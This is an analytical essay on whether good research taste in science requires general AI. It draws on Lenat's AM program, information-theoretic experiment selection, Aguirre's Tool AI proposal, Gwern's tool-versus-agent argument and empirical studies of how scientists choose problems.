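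Three other people had already published much the same idea. Udny Yule used it to explain how many species belong to each genus, D. G. Champernowne to explain incomes, and Benoit Mandelbrot to explain language. This is quite good evidence for the narrow-learning view, since each reached the idea through a single subject. It took wider interests to see that one mechanism might explain all these patterns and the sizes of cities too.

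### A program that chose its own questions

BACON works on whatever data people give it, but AM, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford, had no assigned problem. Lenat started it with 115 elementary concepts, mostly about sets and none about number, and about 250 rules of thumb for inventing new concepts and judging how interesting they were (Lenat, 1976, *AM*).

AM kept a list of possible tasks and gave each one a priority:

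priority = √(R₁² + R₂² + …)/1,000 × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C)

Each R is the strength of one reason for doing the task. A is the worth of the type of action, F is the worth of the aspect of the concept that the task concerns, and C is the worth of the concept. All of these range from 0 to 1,000, and the program caps the first factor at 1.

For example, one task was to check examples of prime numbers. At the time, checking had a worth of 100, examples 700 and primes 800, so the bracket comes to 20 + 210 + 400 = 630. The four reasons for the task had strengths of 200, 300, 200 and 500, which make the first factor about 0.648. The priority is therefore about 408, which allowed the task about 41 seconds of computer time. Lenat chose the formula as a first guess and never needed to change it.

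Other rules raised or lowered a concept's worth. A concept gained worth if it was connected to other interesting concepts, or if examples of it were neither too common nor too rare. One rule was to look at the inputs for which an operation gives an extreme result. When AM applied this rule to the operation that lists a number's divisors, it picked out the numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes. It then conjectured, correctly, that every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, traces that conjecture to a rule that restricts an operation to an interesting set of inputs. AM restricted addition to primes and found that the results were the even numbers.

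AM's best result concerned numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12. The program kept returning to them, and Lenat was unhappy about the time this took because he "knew" that primes were far more valuable. But the numbers turned out to have a regular pattern in their prime factors, and he later learned that the great mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied them in 1915. In this case, a few hundred crude rules guided the choice of problem better than Lenat's own taste did.

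They did not have better taste overall. By Lenat's own count, AM defined about 200 new concepts. About 130 were reasonable to explore, and about two dozen were important. Most of the rest were hopeless, such as the set of even primes, which contains only 2. He counted two moments of great insight and about forty of "stupid misdirection".

### Why AM ran dry

AM stopped producing good ideas once it got past elementary number theory. Lenat blamed a lack of suitable rules more than a lack of computer time. His rules, which he called "compiled hindsight", came mostly from what mathematicians had already learned. AM could invent new concepts but not good new rules for judging them. Lenat and Brown reached the same conclusion in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, and found that getting a program to discover such rules was much harder than Lenat had expected.

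Haase found a more specific fault in the step that took AM from sets to numbers. AM had a concept of two lists having the same length. One rule made such lists identical by replacing every item with the letter T, so any list of five things became five Ts. Lenat named these strings of Ts "Numbers". But the rule could recognize only a few simple changes to lists, so once every item was a T, it had nothing more to work on and never worked again. Haase also pointed out that the strings seemed like numbers partly because of the name Lenat gave them, since in the program they were just lists of Ts.

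This was part of a wider dispute about how much of AM's success was Lenat's. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in a critique also titled *AM*, complained that AM performed impressively but its techniques were obscure, which made it hard for other researchers to build on. Lenat himself had worried that if he already knew an idea, he might unconsciously have built a path to it into his rules, and that users could steer the program by choosing among its leading tasks.

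Lenat and Brown credited much of AM's success to the way it represented concepts. It stored them as short programs in the language Lisp, which is so close to mathematics that a small change to one meaningful definition often produces another. That would make AM's rules look cleverer than they were. One of Lenat's experiments is some evidence in the rules' favor. He spent about two days adding concepts from plane geometry, and AM was almost as productive there with its old rules, though geometry is still mathematics. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, said AM succeeded in its behavior but failed in method because nobody ran the follow-up studies that could have explained why it worked and why it stopped.

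AM therefore shows that a narrow system can have some taste for a while, but not that it can keep its taste up to date as its own discoveries change the field.

### Learning what is interesting

Newer programs learn what AM's designer had to write by hand. In 2024 Gabriel Poesia and colleagues presented Minimo, which starts with the axioms of a small area of mathematics, such as arithmetic, and a neural network with no prior training. It proposes conjectures, tries to prove them, and trains on the results, so that its later conjectures are harder but still feasible for it to prove. Minimo is about as narrow as a system can be, and it gets better at choosing which problems to try. But it learns to judge how difficult a theorem is, not how interesting, and many difficult theorems are uninteresting.

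In 2025 George Tsoukalas and colleagues tried to measure interest more directly by having a language model write short programs that score how interesting a mathematical concept is. They repeatedly kept and improved the best programs. A search guided by these programs was better at finding known concepts in elementary number theory and the theory of finite fields than one guided by measures written by hand. The finished programs are narrow, but the language model that wrote them was trained on a very wide range of text. This approach might still suit someone who wants to use only narrow systems in the laboratory, since a general system could write the measure once and not be used again.

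### How much an experiment can teach

Statisticians have a formula for choosing experiments that needs no interestingness rules. In 1956 the British statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by how much uncertainty it should remove. This is its expected information gain:

EIG(e) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y, e)]

Here θ is the unknown truth, e is the experiment and y is its result. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to the sum of −p log₂ p over all the hypotheses, where p is each hypothesis's probability. If n hypotheses are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ n bits. The formula takes the uncertainty before the experiment and subtracts the average uncertainty remaining afterward.

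Suppose a laboratory's cells keep dying and four causes are equally likely: bacteria, a virus, the wrong temperature or toxic plastic. The uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Whatever its result, a perfect test for infection leaves two equally likely causes, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so the test yields 2 − 1 = 1 bit of information.

A thermometer reading separates one of the four equally likely causes from the other three. It has a 1/4 chance of identifying the cause, which leaves no uncertainty, and a 3/4 chance of leaving three possible causes, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is about 1.19 bits, down from 2, so the thermometer yields about 0.81 bits of information.

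The infection test is therefore better if it is perfect. If it is wrong one time in ten, it yields only about 0.53 bits, which is less than the thermometer yields. The thermometer is probably also much cheaper. The formula leaves out cost, but a researcher can easily divide the bits by it.

This seems to support the narrow-learning view, because everything in the calculation concerns cell culture. A system that knew the likely causes of cell death and the accuracy of each test could make good choices without knowing anything about unrelated subjects, so it would have at least part of experimental taste.

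But somebody has to think of the four hypotheses first. In 1900 the formula could have ranked tests of the existing explanations of Mercury's orbit, but it could not have led to general relativity, which nobody had proposed yet, because no result can raise the probability of a hypothesis that the calculation leaves out. Simon thought the best things to come out of experiments are often possibilities nobody could have imagined beforehand, and the formula leaves these out when it scores an experiment.

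The formula also can't tell which question deserves the bits. One bit about why some cells died counts the same as one bit about whether a vaccine works. Decision theorists deal with this by measuring the value of information:

VOI(e) = E[max E(U | y)] − max E(U)

U is how good the outcome is, and each "max" means choosing the action with the best expected outcome. The first term is how well people can expect to do if they see the result before choosing, and the second is how well they can expect to do if they choose now. If no possible result would change what anyone does, the experiment is worth nothing, however many bits it yields.

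That definition of a worthwhile experiment is better but much harder to use. A laboratory can estimate what healthy cells are worth to it, but in basic research the relevant actions include later projects that nobody has thought of yet. When Mojica saw the repeats in 1992, no one could have included gene editing in the calculation.

One account holds that research taste is a learned shortcut for estimating the value of information. Experienced researchers can't calculate that value in full, but they have seen many experiments and their results, so they get a feel for which proposals are likely to teach them something. Strong chess players similarly notice a good move without working through every reply.

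If that account is right, taste probably depends heavily on experience in a field. A chemist has no instinct for which calculation will reveal something about an unfamiliar mathematical object. Some habits seem to carry over, such as looking for surprises and planning several steps ahead, but a researcher has to learn what counts as surprising from the subject itself. The account also suggests that taste can be learned, because a shortcut can be useful without being exact.

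### Learning from a field's own record

The modern argument for the narrow-learning view is that a machine could get that experience from the record each field leaves of which results people followed up, which proposals they funded, and what reviewers praised or attacked. These choices reflect the field's standards, including ones that nobody can state. A system that learns to predict the choices must pick up some of those standards, and it may not need to know much else. This is why researchers have trained models on citations and abstracts.

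Polanyi's point about tacit knowledge doesn't undermine the argument, because the system learns from examples, as his medical students did with X-rays. Learning from examples could also avoid AM's main weakness, which was that Lenat would have had to write new rules for each new area. A learning system can instead retrain as the record grows.

Goldfeder and colleagues give a general reason to expect narrow systems to do well. No learning method is best for every possible problem, so a system does better by making assumptions that suit its own problems. A narrow system can also put all its capacity into one task instead of spreading it over unrelated ones. This is a strong argument against teaching a chemistry system to play chess, but a weaker one against teaching it physics, which may well be related to its task. On the generality view, nobody can know in advance which subjects are unrelated.

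A narrow learner also needs reasonable expectations about things it has not seen. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Stephen Wolfram trained small neural networks on part of a simple wave. They reproduced that part fairly well but failed to continue it, and their wrong continuations depended on the mathematical functions built into them. He expected training on many kinds of functions to solve the problem, which is an argument for more breadth, though only within mathematics.

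The record has serious gaps. It shows the work that researchers noticed, which, as with CRISPR, is not always the work that deserved notice. Failed projects are often missing from it. Simon noted that studies of discovery mostly cover first-rate scientists and that unproductive ones might work quite differently. But if unproductive scientists use the same strategies, copying successful ones will help less than it seems.

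Simon told researchers to choose a question whose answer someone would care about, and to avoid "hot" problems unless they had a secret weapon, because everybody else would be working on them. A model that learns what attracts attention will tend to recommend those hot problems. One of Simon's secret weapons was a different background from most people in the field, which a system trained only on that field's record cannot have. A research group could get around this by combining the model with people or systems from elsewhere, but then the taste would not all come from a narrow source.

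These gaps probably matter less for routine choices than for great ones. Most researchers need to know which of several sensible next steps is likely to work and to interest their colleagues. The record contains many examples of such choices, but very few of someone correctly ignoring the field's standards.

### Who set up the search?

Critics object that in all of this work, people had already defined the space to be searched. Researchers chose BACON's variables and AM's starting concepts, and a model trained on a field's record learns from questions that people thought worth asking. On this view, the programs seem to have taste because people with taste prepared the problem.

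Simon and colleagues replied that there is no formal test for whether programmers built the answer into a program. One can only inspect the program for assumptions that fit just the case at hand, and they found few in BACON or AM. Simon added that every discovery is a small step from what came before, so a theory of discovery may take the earlier steps as given. Human scientists also start from earlier work. Kepler took the Sun-centered system from Copernicus and most of his data from Tycho Brahe. Simon also thought that other programs could choose variables, instruments and ways to represent a problem, since these choices are searches too.

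The reply works well for Kepler's law, because astronomers had known the planets' periods and relative distances since Copernicus. It works badly for Snell's law, because BACON was told to use sines, which made its problem much easier than the one earlier scientists faced. In the second century Ptolemy measured how light bends, and Kepler later looked for the law and failed. The reply therefore works only if the program starts with no more than the discoverer had, and people have to check this case by case.

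Simon and colleagues accepted that the suspicion would remain until such a program made a substantial discovery that was new to the world. A computer search met that standard in 2000. Wolfram wanted the simplest axiom from which all of ordinary logic follows. The simplest one then known used nine operations, and his computer searched the possibilities systematically and found one that used six. Nobody knew that answer beforehand, so nobody could have hidden it in the program. But the program needed no taste to find it, because Wolfram had chosen the question and "simplest" gave the computer an exact test for the answer.

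## The case for leaving taste to human scientists

Supporters of the human-direction view want much of science to work as Wolfram's search did, with a person choosing the question and a machine looking for the answer. They can accept that research taste requires general intelligence, because human scientists already have it.

### Tools for the scientists who already exist

Aguirre's remark that we already have nuclear physicists is part of a longer argument for what he calls Tool AI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets two conditions for such a tool. People must be closely involved in what it does and make the important decisions themselves. Where it acts alone, its makers must be able to state how likely it is to overstep its limits and justify that estimate. Choosing what to study is surely one of a laboratory's important decisions, so Tool AI, by definition, would leave taste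 to people.

He expects humanity to lose "surprisingly little" this way. Narrow systems already beat people at some kinds of scientific prediction, and he thinks biologists and chemists would gain enormously from better tools. He acknowledges that delaying cures would do real harm, but he would accept the delay because waiting leaves the choice open. If general AI has a huge benefit that tools cannot provide, people can build it once they know how to make it safe, and almost everyone will still benefit. The exceptions are those who die in the meantime, who could number in the millions if the delay is long.

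This argument is about danger, and it could hold even if machines had much better taste than people. We can use it to judge when human direction would be worth its drawbacks, but not how large those drawbacks are.

One of Aguirre's examples suggests that the loss could be larger than he expects. Driving looks like a narrow task, and fairly small AI systems do it well most of the time, but he notes that making a self-driving car reliable enough for the road takes extensive knowledge of the world. A narrow research tool might likewise process ordinary samples well but mishandle an unusual one, and a scientist who never sees that sample cannot apply her taste to it.

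Aguirre also describes systems between the extremes. A developer could spend half of a computing budget on broad training and the rest on a few specialties. The resulting system would combine near-human general intelligence with superhuman skill in those specialties. It might well notice the odd sample, but it would not be narrow.

### Does medicine lack intelligence?

Emilia Javorsky is a physician who has run clinical trials and co-founded companies. She works at the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, so the two are not independent sources. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) argues that a shortage of intelligence is not the main obstacle in medicine. She blames missing data, the complexity of the body, regulation, and incentives that reward the wrong work. She also points out that a trial cannot run faster than the disease progresses in the patients.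 She would rather spend money on tools for specific problems, such as predicting which drugs are toxic, than on superintelligence.

Her evidence is partly historical. By some estimates, medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, yet the number of new drugs approved each year has stayed flat for decades. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because doubling every 73 days means growing 32-fold in a year, and understanding of diseases such as cancer did not grow that fast. The estimate must mostly count papers and data. A field that produces many papers and few cures could be short of money or patients, but it could also be choosing its problems badly.

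Slow trials may even make taste more valuable. Suppose that one in ten candidate drugs works and a hospital can run three trials in a decade. If it picks candidates at random, it has a 27% chance of finding a working drug. If better judgment raises the success rate of its picks to three in ten, that chance rises to 66%. With thirty trials, even random picks would succeed at least once 96% of the time, so judgment would matter much less.

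Javorsky's argument is strongest where good drugs already exist and are waiting for money, patients or approval, because better choices about what to develop would only add to the backlog. It is weaker where trials fail because the drug was a bad idea. She gives a good reply to the more extravagant promises about AI by showing that intelligence cannot remove every delay, but she does not show that human taste is good enough.

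### Where research needs judgment

Three economists have tried to say which parts of research people should keep. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, divide a project into four stages: finding a question, having an idea that might answer it, turning the idea into designs, and testing them. They write the productivity of science as a product of four numbers, one for each stage in that order:

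ω = α × β × γ × δ

If a tool makes a team ten times as productive at design, γ rises tenfold and so does ω. If the tool also leads the team to choose questions that are half as fruitful, α halves and ω rises only fivefold.

The same formula can express how much output is lost when people choose the questions. If a machine could find questions twice as fruitful as the ones people find, a team that kept the choice for itself would produce half of what it could. If the machine were no better than people at finding questions, the team would lose nothing by choosing them itself, however good the machine was at everything else. So the dispute over whether human direction brings large losses is partly about α, which nobody knows how to measure well. The formula leaves out the time that fast tools spend waiting for slow people.

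Agrawal and colleagues think AI has helped most with design. A model can do well there if there are too many possibilities for people to survey and plenty of data to learn from, as with AlphaFold. Language models might also suggest ideas, and software can help analyze tests. People keep their advantage on tasks where data are scarce and judgment matters a lot. Choosing a question is an obvious candidate, since there are few good records of great choices to learn from, though the economists do not say it is the only such stage.

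By judgment they mean the ability to see what matters, practically and morally, about how the world is or might be. It includes guessing at causes and making analogies, which a machine might learn, but also weighing conflicting goals and understanding how outcomes feel to the people who live with them. The definition therefore combines two reasons for leaving taste to people, one about who chooses better and one about whose purposes the choice should serve.

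The economists assume that good judgment across all of science will stay hard for AI for about ten years, but they do not rule out that AI will eventually match people. They also assume that any true AGI would have judgment as good as a person's. That leaves open whether a narrower system could have good judgment too, so it is not the generality view.

### Who chooses better?

If people have better taste than machines, it makes sense to let people choose the problems. This argument gets some support from Hall and Myers's finding that the newest models mostly failed to pick better questions than a leading political scientist, and from the difficulty of checking such choices. Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, describes a debate with the journalist Kelsey Piper, who expects AI to transform the world but doubts that it will do much for cancer research. Piper argues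 that language models are good at tasks with verifiable results, and that many of the tasks involved in curing cancer don't have them. Problem selection is one of the hardest things in science to verify, because nobody can rerun a decade to see what a different choice would have brought.

But an advantage in skill can disappear. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes how this happened in "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters won by leaving most of the play to programs and choosing among their suggestions. By about 2007, human partners' mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, decided more and more games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

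For some years, a person and a chess program made a strong team, but eventually the program played better alone. Research could go the same way, though probably more slowly. A chess team learns within hours which partner made the mistake, while a laboratory may wait years for such feedback and still not know whether the other options were better. That makes it harder to train a machine to choose research problems, but also harder for scientists to notice when their own choices have become the weak point.

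Anyone who relies only on this argument should be willing to hand each part of taste over to machines once they surpass people at it. They might hand over experimental taste long before problem selection, because experiments give quicker feedback.

### Whose purposes?

The other argument holds even if people are no better at choosing problems. In *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, the computer scientist Chenhao Tan (2025) notes that most species have no use for science, and argues that what counts as an important problem or a breakthrough depends on what people value and need. Money, time and attention are limited, so somebody has to decide which needs come first. Even a goal as clear as curing cancer requires such decisions, because nobody can run every possible trial.

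The formula for the value of information combines probabilities, which concern how the world is, with U, which measures how good each outcome would be. Tan has a strong case that U must come from people, but the argument doesn't extend to the probabilities, because having the right purposes does not make anyone better at estimating them. For example, a health ministry can decide that malaria matters more than baldness without knowing which of the parasite's proteins to study.

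In basic research, setting the goal is harder to separate from the rest of the work, because scientists often discover what they want to know only while working on a problem. Tan therefore thinks that problem selection continues throughout a project. A team that set the goal and left everything else to a machine would give up many later decisions about what matters.

A machine can learn what people value to some extent. Tong and colleagues' judging model already predicts which papers other scientists will cite. But if people should choose because the purposes are theirs, even a good prediction of their choice can't replace it, just as a pollster who could forecast every election perfectly would not gain the right to appoint the government. People may still delegate the choice, as patients often do with doctors, and a funding agency could reasonably let a machine divide up part of its budget.

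Tan adds that nobody can hold a machine accountable for its choices. That is a good reason to make a person responsible for them, but that person need not make every choice herself. The head of a hospital answers for operations she could not perform, and this works as long as she, or someone she trusts, can tell good surgery from bad. Similarly, a research director's approval of a machine's choice of problems would mean very little if nobody at the institute could judge that choice.

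Tan also worries that scientists will stop understanding their own subjects, and compares this to bringing a forklift to the gym, where it can lift the weights but nobody gets stronger. How much this matters depends on the field. A cancer patient mainly wants a drug that works. In cosmology, understanding is most of what people hope to gain, so a theory that no human could follow would be worth much less.

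Tan has an interest in the outcome, having helped build hypogenic.ai, a website where scientists rate and choose among research ideas from people and machines. But Tan also wants AI systems to draw hypotheses from data and the literature and to write complete plans for testing them. That sounds like work for a general system, and Tan does not ask for AI to be narrow. The argument from human purposes therefore supports keeping people in charge of what science is for, but it gives no particular reason to ban general AI.

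### Knowing without acting

Some people accept that taste needs broad knowledge but see no reason why a system with that knowledge should act by itself. Aguirre's passive oracles fit this view, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has proposed a similar system called Scientist AI. One part would form theories to explain observations and estimate how likely each theory is, and another would use those theories to answer questions. The system would not pursue goals of its own.

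Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of tool AI, said in a passage Gwern quotes that a tool and an agent both work out which action would best achieve some aim, given the data. The tool then reports the result to its user, while the agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, compares routes and shows the best one, but the user decides whether to take it. A research oracle could likewise compare fifty experiments and leave the scientist to pick one.

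Gwern replies that a system which cannot act will also be worse at learning. Learning involves choices such as which part of the input to focus on, how long to work on a question, which examples to train on and which data to gather next. The methods that teach a system to act well also teach it to make these choices well. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always just answer questions, so it can match the tool where action is useless and beat it where action helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act and does not show how large the advantage is.

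Choosing each experiment after seeing the previous result can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a biologist has 15 doses of a drug and wants to find the lowest one that kills a cell culture, knowing that every higher dose will kill it too. If she must fix her plan in advance, she has to test all 15 doses to be sure of the answer. If she can choose as she goes, she starts with the eighth dose, rules out half the remaining possibilities with each test, and always finishes in four tests.

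But the biologist would save just as many tests with a passive system. It could recommend the eighth dose, wait for her to report the result, and then recommend another. She would still need only four tests. The saving comes from choosing each test based on earlier results, and a person can approve or refuse each one.

Most of the other choices on Gwern's list take place inside the computer. A system that decides which paragraph of a paper to focus on is not acting on the outside world. Aguirre can allow these choices because he uses "autonomy" to mean independence of action.

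General models also get much of their breadth from text people have already written. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how a model first learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward it for doing tasks well, which teaches it to solve science problems, among other things. Gwern may therefore be right that reading is not enough, but a model can practice on problems during training without anyone later letting it run a laboratory.

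The reply to Gwern works less well when there are too many choices for a person to consider. A biologist can think about four recommendations, but not four million. The reply also assumes that she does consider them. Gwern points out that a navigation app doesn't steer any cars but still changes a city's traffic, because so many drivers follow its directions. Similarly, if a laboratory always ran the top experiment on an oracle's list, the taste would come from the oracle, even though the staff could refuse any suggestion.

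Aguirre admits that making a system much broader or more capable also tends to make it more autonomous, and that a very capable general system may be easy to turn into an agent. He suggests weakening its ability to plan, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Such an oracle wouldn't answer "Which experiment should we run next?", but it could still estimate what each experiment would probably show, and the scientist would decide which result was most worth having. She would have the breadth of a general system and still choose the problems herself, though without any help the system could have given in choosing them.

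### What a cap on computing measures

A cap on training compute, the number of operations used to train a system, applies equally to narrow and general systems. A developer could spend 10²⁶ operations on protein data or on text about every subject. Aguirre proposes a cap of 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ operations per second when a system runs, and he would require developers to report anything above 10²⁵ operations or 10¹⁸ per second. By his figures, AlphaFold took a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train the language model GPT-4, so the cap would easily allow it. But the cap would also allow many of the best general models. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train (a tenth of Aguirre's cap).

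Better methods will let developers fit more capable models under any fixed cap. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. Even at the lower rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations a year from now.

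Aguirre calls compute limits a somewhat blunt tool and relies on them mainly to prevent superintelligence. To discourage AGI, he would make developers legally responsible for any harm from systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, even if the developers were not at fault. Developers could avoid this strict liability by showing that their system is weak, narrow or passive, or that they can guarantee its safety. A narrow chemistry model and a broad but passive oracle could both be exempt, so scientists could still consult a general system about which problems to choose. But Aguirre thinks an expert system for virology should probably face stricter rules even if it is both narrow and passive.

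## Whether scientists' own taste is general or tied to a field

Human scientists are the best-documented example of good research taste, so the breadth of their taste is a clue to how broad a machine's would have to be. If the generality view is right, scientists' best choices should often depend on knowledge from outside their field, and a good scientist who changes fields should keep much of her taste. If the narrow-learning view is right, good choices should depend almost entirely on knowledge of the field, and a scientist who changes fields should have to learn taste again.

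### A year in four laboratories

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. In *How scientists think*, a chapter from the 1990s, he explains that he concentrated on their weekly meetings because scientists reason aloud there and he didn't trust their memories. After one group made a discovery during a meeting he was taping, he asked the researcher involved four times over the next nine months how it had happened. The researcher never recalled the comparisons that had led to it.

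Dunbar found 99 analogies in 16 meetings, four from each laboratory, counting only cases where someone used one thing to explain or rethink another. Forty compared things within the same organism, 57 compared things in two different organisms, and only two drew on something outside biology. Scientists used those two to explain something to colleagues, in one case by comparing a chance result to a monkey typing Shakespeare. All 23 analogies they used to form hypotheses came from within biology. A typical one might guess what a malaria gene does from what a similar gene does in clams. The scientists found 31 of the 57 cross-species analogies by searching a database for genes with similar sequences, which a narrow system could also do.

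The scientists were also good at seeing which similarities mattered. Dunbar and Blanchette report in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition* that the scientists often matched things by underlying structure, whereas people in psychology experiments tend to match them by surface features. Knowing the subject well probably helps them do this.

These counts favor the narrow-learning view, but biology is a broad field. A mind that can reason about clams, malaria and HIV is much more general than a protein-structure predictor. According to *Kevin Dunbar*, a blog post about a talk he gave in 2010, laboratories that were not making progress tended to explain *E. coli* findings with other *E. coli* findings. Some breadth within biology may therefore help, though four laboratories are too few to be sure.

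A single distant analogy could also matter more than dozens of close ones. Dunbar suspects that the famous examples are partly myth, because scientists forget the small steps that led to a discovery and later explain it with a striking comparison. Some historians now doubt that the solar system led Ernest Rutherford to his model of the atom, or that a snake led August Kekulé to the structure of benzene. Maxwell's idle wheels are harder to dismiss, because he built them into his model.

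Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker also studied surprising results in four meetings of one laboratory. The scientists reported results for 70 experimental conditions and had made predictions for 40 of them. Eighteen of those predictions (45%) were wrong. Dunbar chose this laboratory partly because it had many surprises, but a later account quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Learning from science* says that more than 50% of the data were unexpected across the laboratories, and more than 75% in some.

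With so many surprises, a researcher needs taste to decide which ones to pursue. The group spent far more time on unexpected results than on expected ones (176 exchanges against 23), and 12 of the 18 unexpected results led to new hypotheses. The scientists mostly ignored a surprise if it came early in a project and contradicted only a working assumption behind the experiment. If it contradicted a central belief of the field, they took it seriously from the start. They needed specialist knowledge to tell which beliefs were central.

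In the discovery that Dunbar taped, a researcher expected one kind of immune cell to go to the heart and another to the joints, but found both kinds in both places. Until then, everyone had assumed that a single mechanism let a cell into an organ and started the disease there. The group worked out that there must be two mechanisms, and every analogy it used in doing so came from biology.

Dunbar thought these scientists reasoned much the same way during breakthroughs as during routine work. He credited their success to choosing difficult, risky topics and balancing them with safer ones. But his counts come from meetings about projects already under way, so they provide good evidence about experimental taste but little evidence about whether choosing the topics took wider knowledge.

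### Familiar sources and a few unusual ones

Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, gives a reason to expect scientists to become narrower. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can respond by studying longer, specializing more and relying on teams. Jones argues that this makes each person less able to innovate, so specializing helps people cope with having too much to learn and doesn't show that breadth is useless. A machine that can read far more than a person might avoid this loss.

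Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, looked for the effects of breadth in 17.9 million papers from all fields. They took every pair of works that a paper cites and noted which two journals the works came from. Then they compared how often each pair of journals appeared together with how often it would appear if they shuffled the citations at random:

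z = (observed count − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation after shuffling

The z is positive when a pairing is more common than chance would predict and negative when the pairing is rarer. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z of 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

Each paper has many such scores. Uzzi and colleagues called a paper conventional if its median score was in the top half of all papers. They called it novel if its 10th-percentile score was below zero, which means that at least a small part of its reference list was unusual. A "hit" was a paper in the top 5% for citations over eight years. For papers published from 1990 to 2000, the number of hits per 100 papers was:

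| | No unusual tail | Unusual tail |
|---|---|---|
| Less conventional overall | 2.05 | 5.33 |
| More conventional overall | 5.82 | 9.11 |

Conventional papers with some unusual pairings were 57% more likely to be highly cited than conventional papers without them, and 71% more likely than unconventional papers with unusual pairings. Familiarity with a field therefore seems to matter at least as much as reaching beyond it. Papers with both features made up only 6.7% of the total. They were highly cited at a rate of 9.11 per 100 and accounted for about 12% of all highly cited papers, so most highly cited papers lacked at least one of the two features.

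These findings are correlations. Better scientists might both cite more widely and write better papers, without the wide reading being the cause. Scientists also choose their references partly for their readers. Uzzi and colleagues point out that Isaac Newton used his new calculus to develop his laws of gravitation but presented them in familiar geometry. An unusual pairing can also fall within a single discipline, and about 60% of cross-disciplinary pairings were no rarer than expected by chance.

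Unusual pairings appeared in 49.7% of papers with three or more authors and 36.1% of papers with one author, though the two groups were equally conventional overall. This fits Jones's account that specialists make up for their narrowness by working together. It also gives some support to the idea that a collection of narrow systems could cover what one of them misses. However, human teammates can explain their fields to one another in ordinary language, which narrow systems may not be able to do.

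### Outsiders

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, asked where surprising work comes from. They used about 19.9 million biomedical papers, 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. Their model learns which keywords, and which cited journals, tend to go together, and then predicts the next year's combinations. The expected number of papers with a given combination is

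λ = (θ₁ₐθ₂ₐ… + θ₁ᵦθ₂ᵦ… + …) × r₁r₂…

The numbers 1, 2 and so on stand for the items in the combination, and a, β and so on for hidden topics that the model finds in the data. Each θ is the probability that an item belongs to a topic, and each r measures an item's popularity. Suppose there are two topics, and two keywords belong to the first with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. The bracket is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the second keyword's probability were 0.1, the bracket would be 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the predicted frequency of the combination would be about a quarter as high. A paper is more surprising when λ is smaller.

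The model distinguished real keyword combinations from random ones about 95% of the time or better, which suggests that most research stays close to earlier work. But surprising papers were more likely to be hits, which Shi and Evans defined as papers in the top 10% for citations among those published in the same year. Biomedical papers with the most surprising keyword combinations were twice as likely as random papers to be hits. Those with the most surprising combinations of cited journals were four times as likely. Papers that were extreme in both ways were about five times as likely, so nearly half of them were hits.

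Shi and Evans then compared three possible sources of surprise: careers that span an unusual mix of fields, teams that bring together people from an unusual mix of fields, and "expeditions", in which scientists publish in a field far from their own. The chance of a hit rose gradually as careers and teams became more unusual, but much faster as expeditions became more surprising. The most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as random papers to be hits. Expeditions still did well when neither the careers nor the team was unusual.

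This counts against the idea that people who know many fields have the best taste. The successful outsiders were often specialists who took what they knew to an audience in a distant field. They presumably needed some grasp of that field, but not of science as a whole.

Citation counts may also make outsiders' taste look better than it is, because useful tools are cited often. One of the 15 most cited papers ever describes software for searching protein and DNA databases. The paper scored in the 97th percentile for surprising journals but only the 15th for surprising keywords. Inventors who patented far from their own area were not significantly more likely to produce hits.

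Shi and Evans could study only published papers, and they did not test whether expeditions into other fields cause success. Suppose that insiders and outsiders each submit 100 papers. Journals accept 50 from insiders, of which 5 become hits, but treat outsiders more harshly, accepting only 10, of which 3.5 become hits on average. Published outsiders then have a hit rate of 35%, against 10% for published insiders, even though outsiders had fewer hits per paper submitted.

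People who change fields look less successful when the evidence includes some of the failures. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examines applicants to doctoral programs outside their original discipline. They were less likely to get in, and those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to have exceptional publication or citation records. A recommendation from someone who published in the new field appeared to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage in admissions, so part of the problem may be a lack of trusted contacts. These students also brought much less expertise with them than an established scientist would.

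An AI researcher who mentors newcomers has likewise concluded that research taste developed in other fields often transfers poorly or comes with harmful habits. This is one person's experience, but it fits the evidence on doctoral students better than it fits the idea that taste is a single skill that works in any field.

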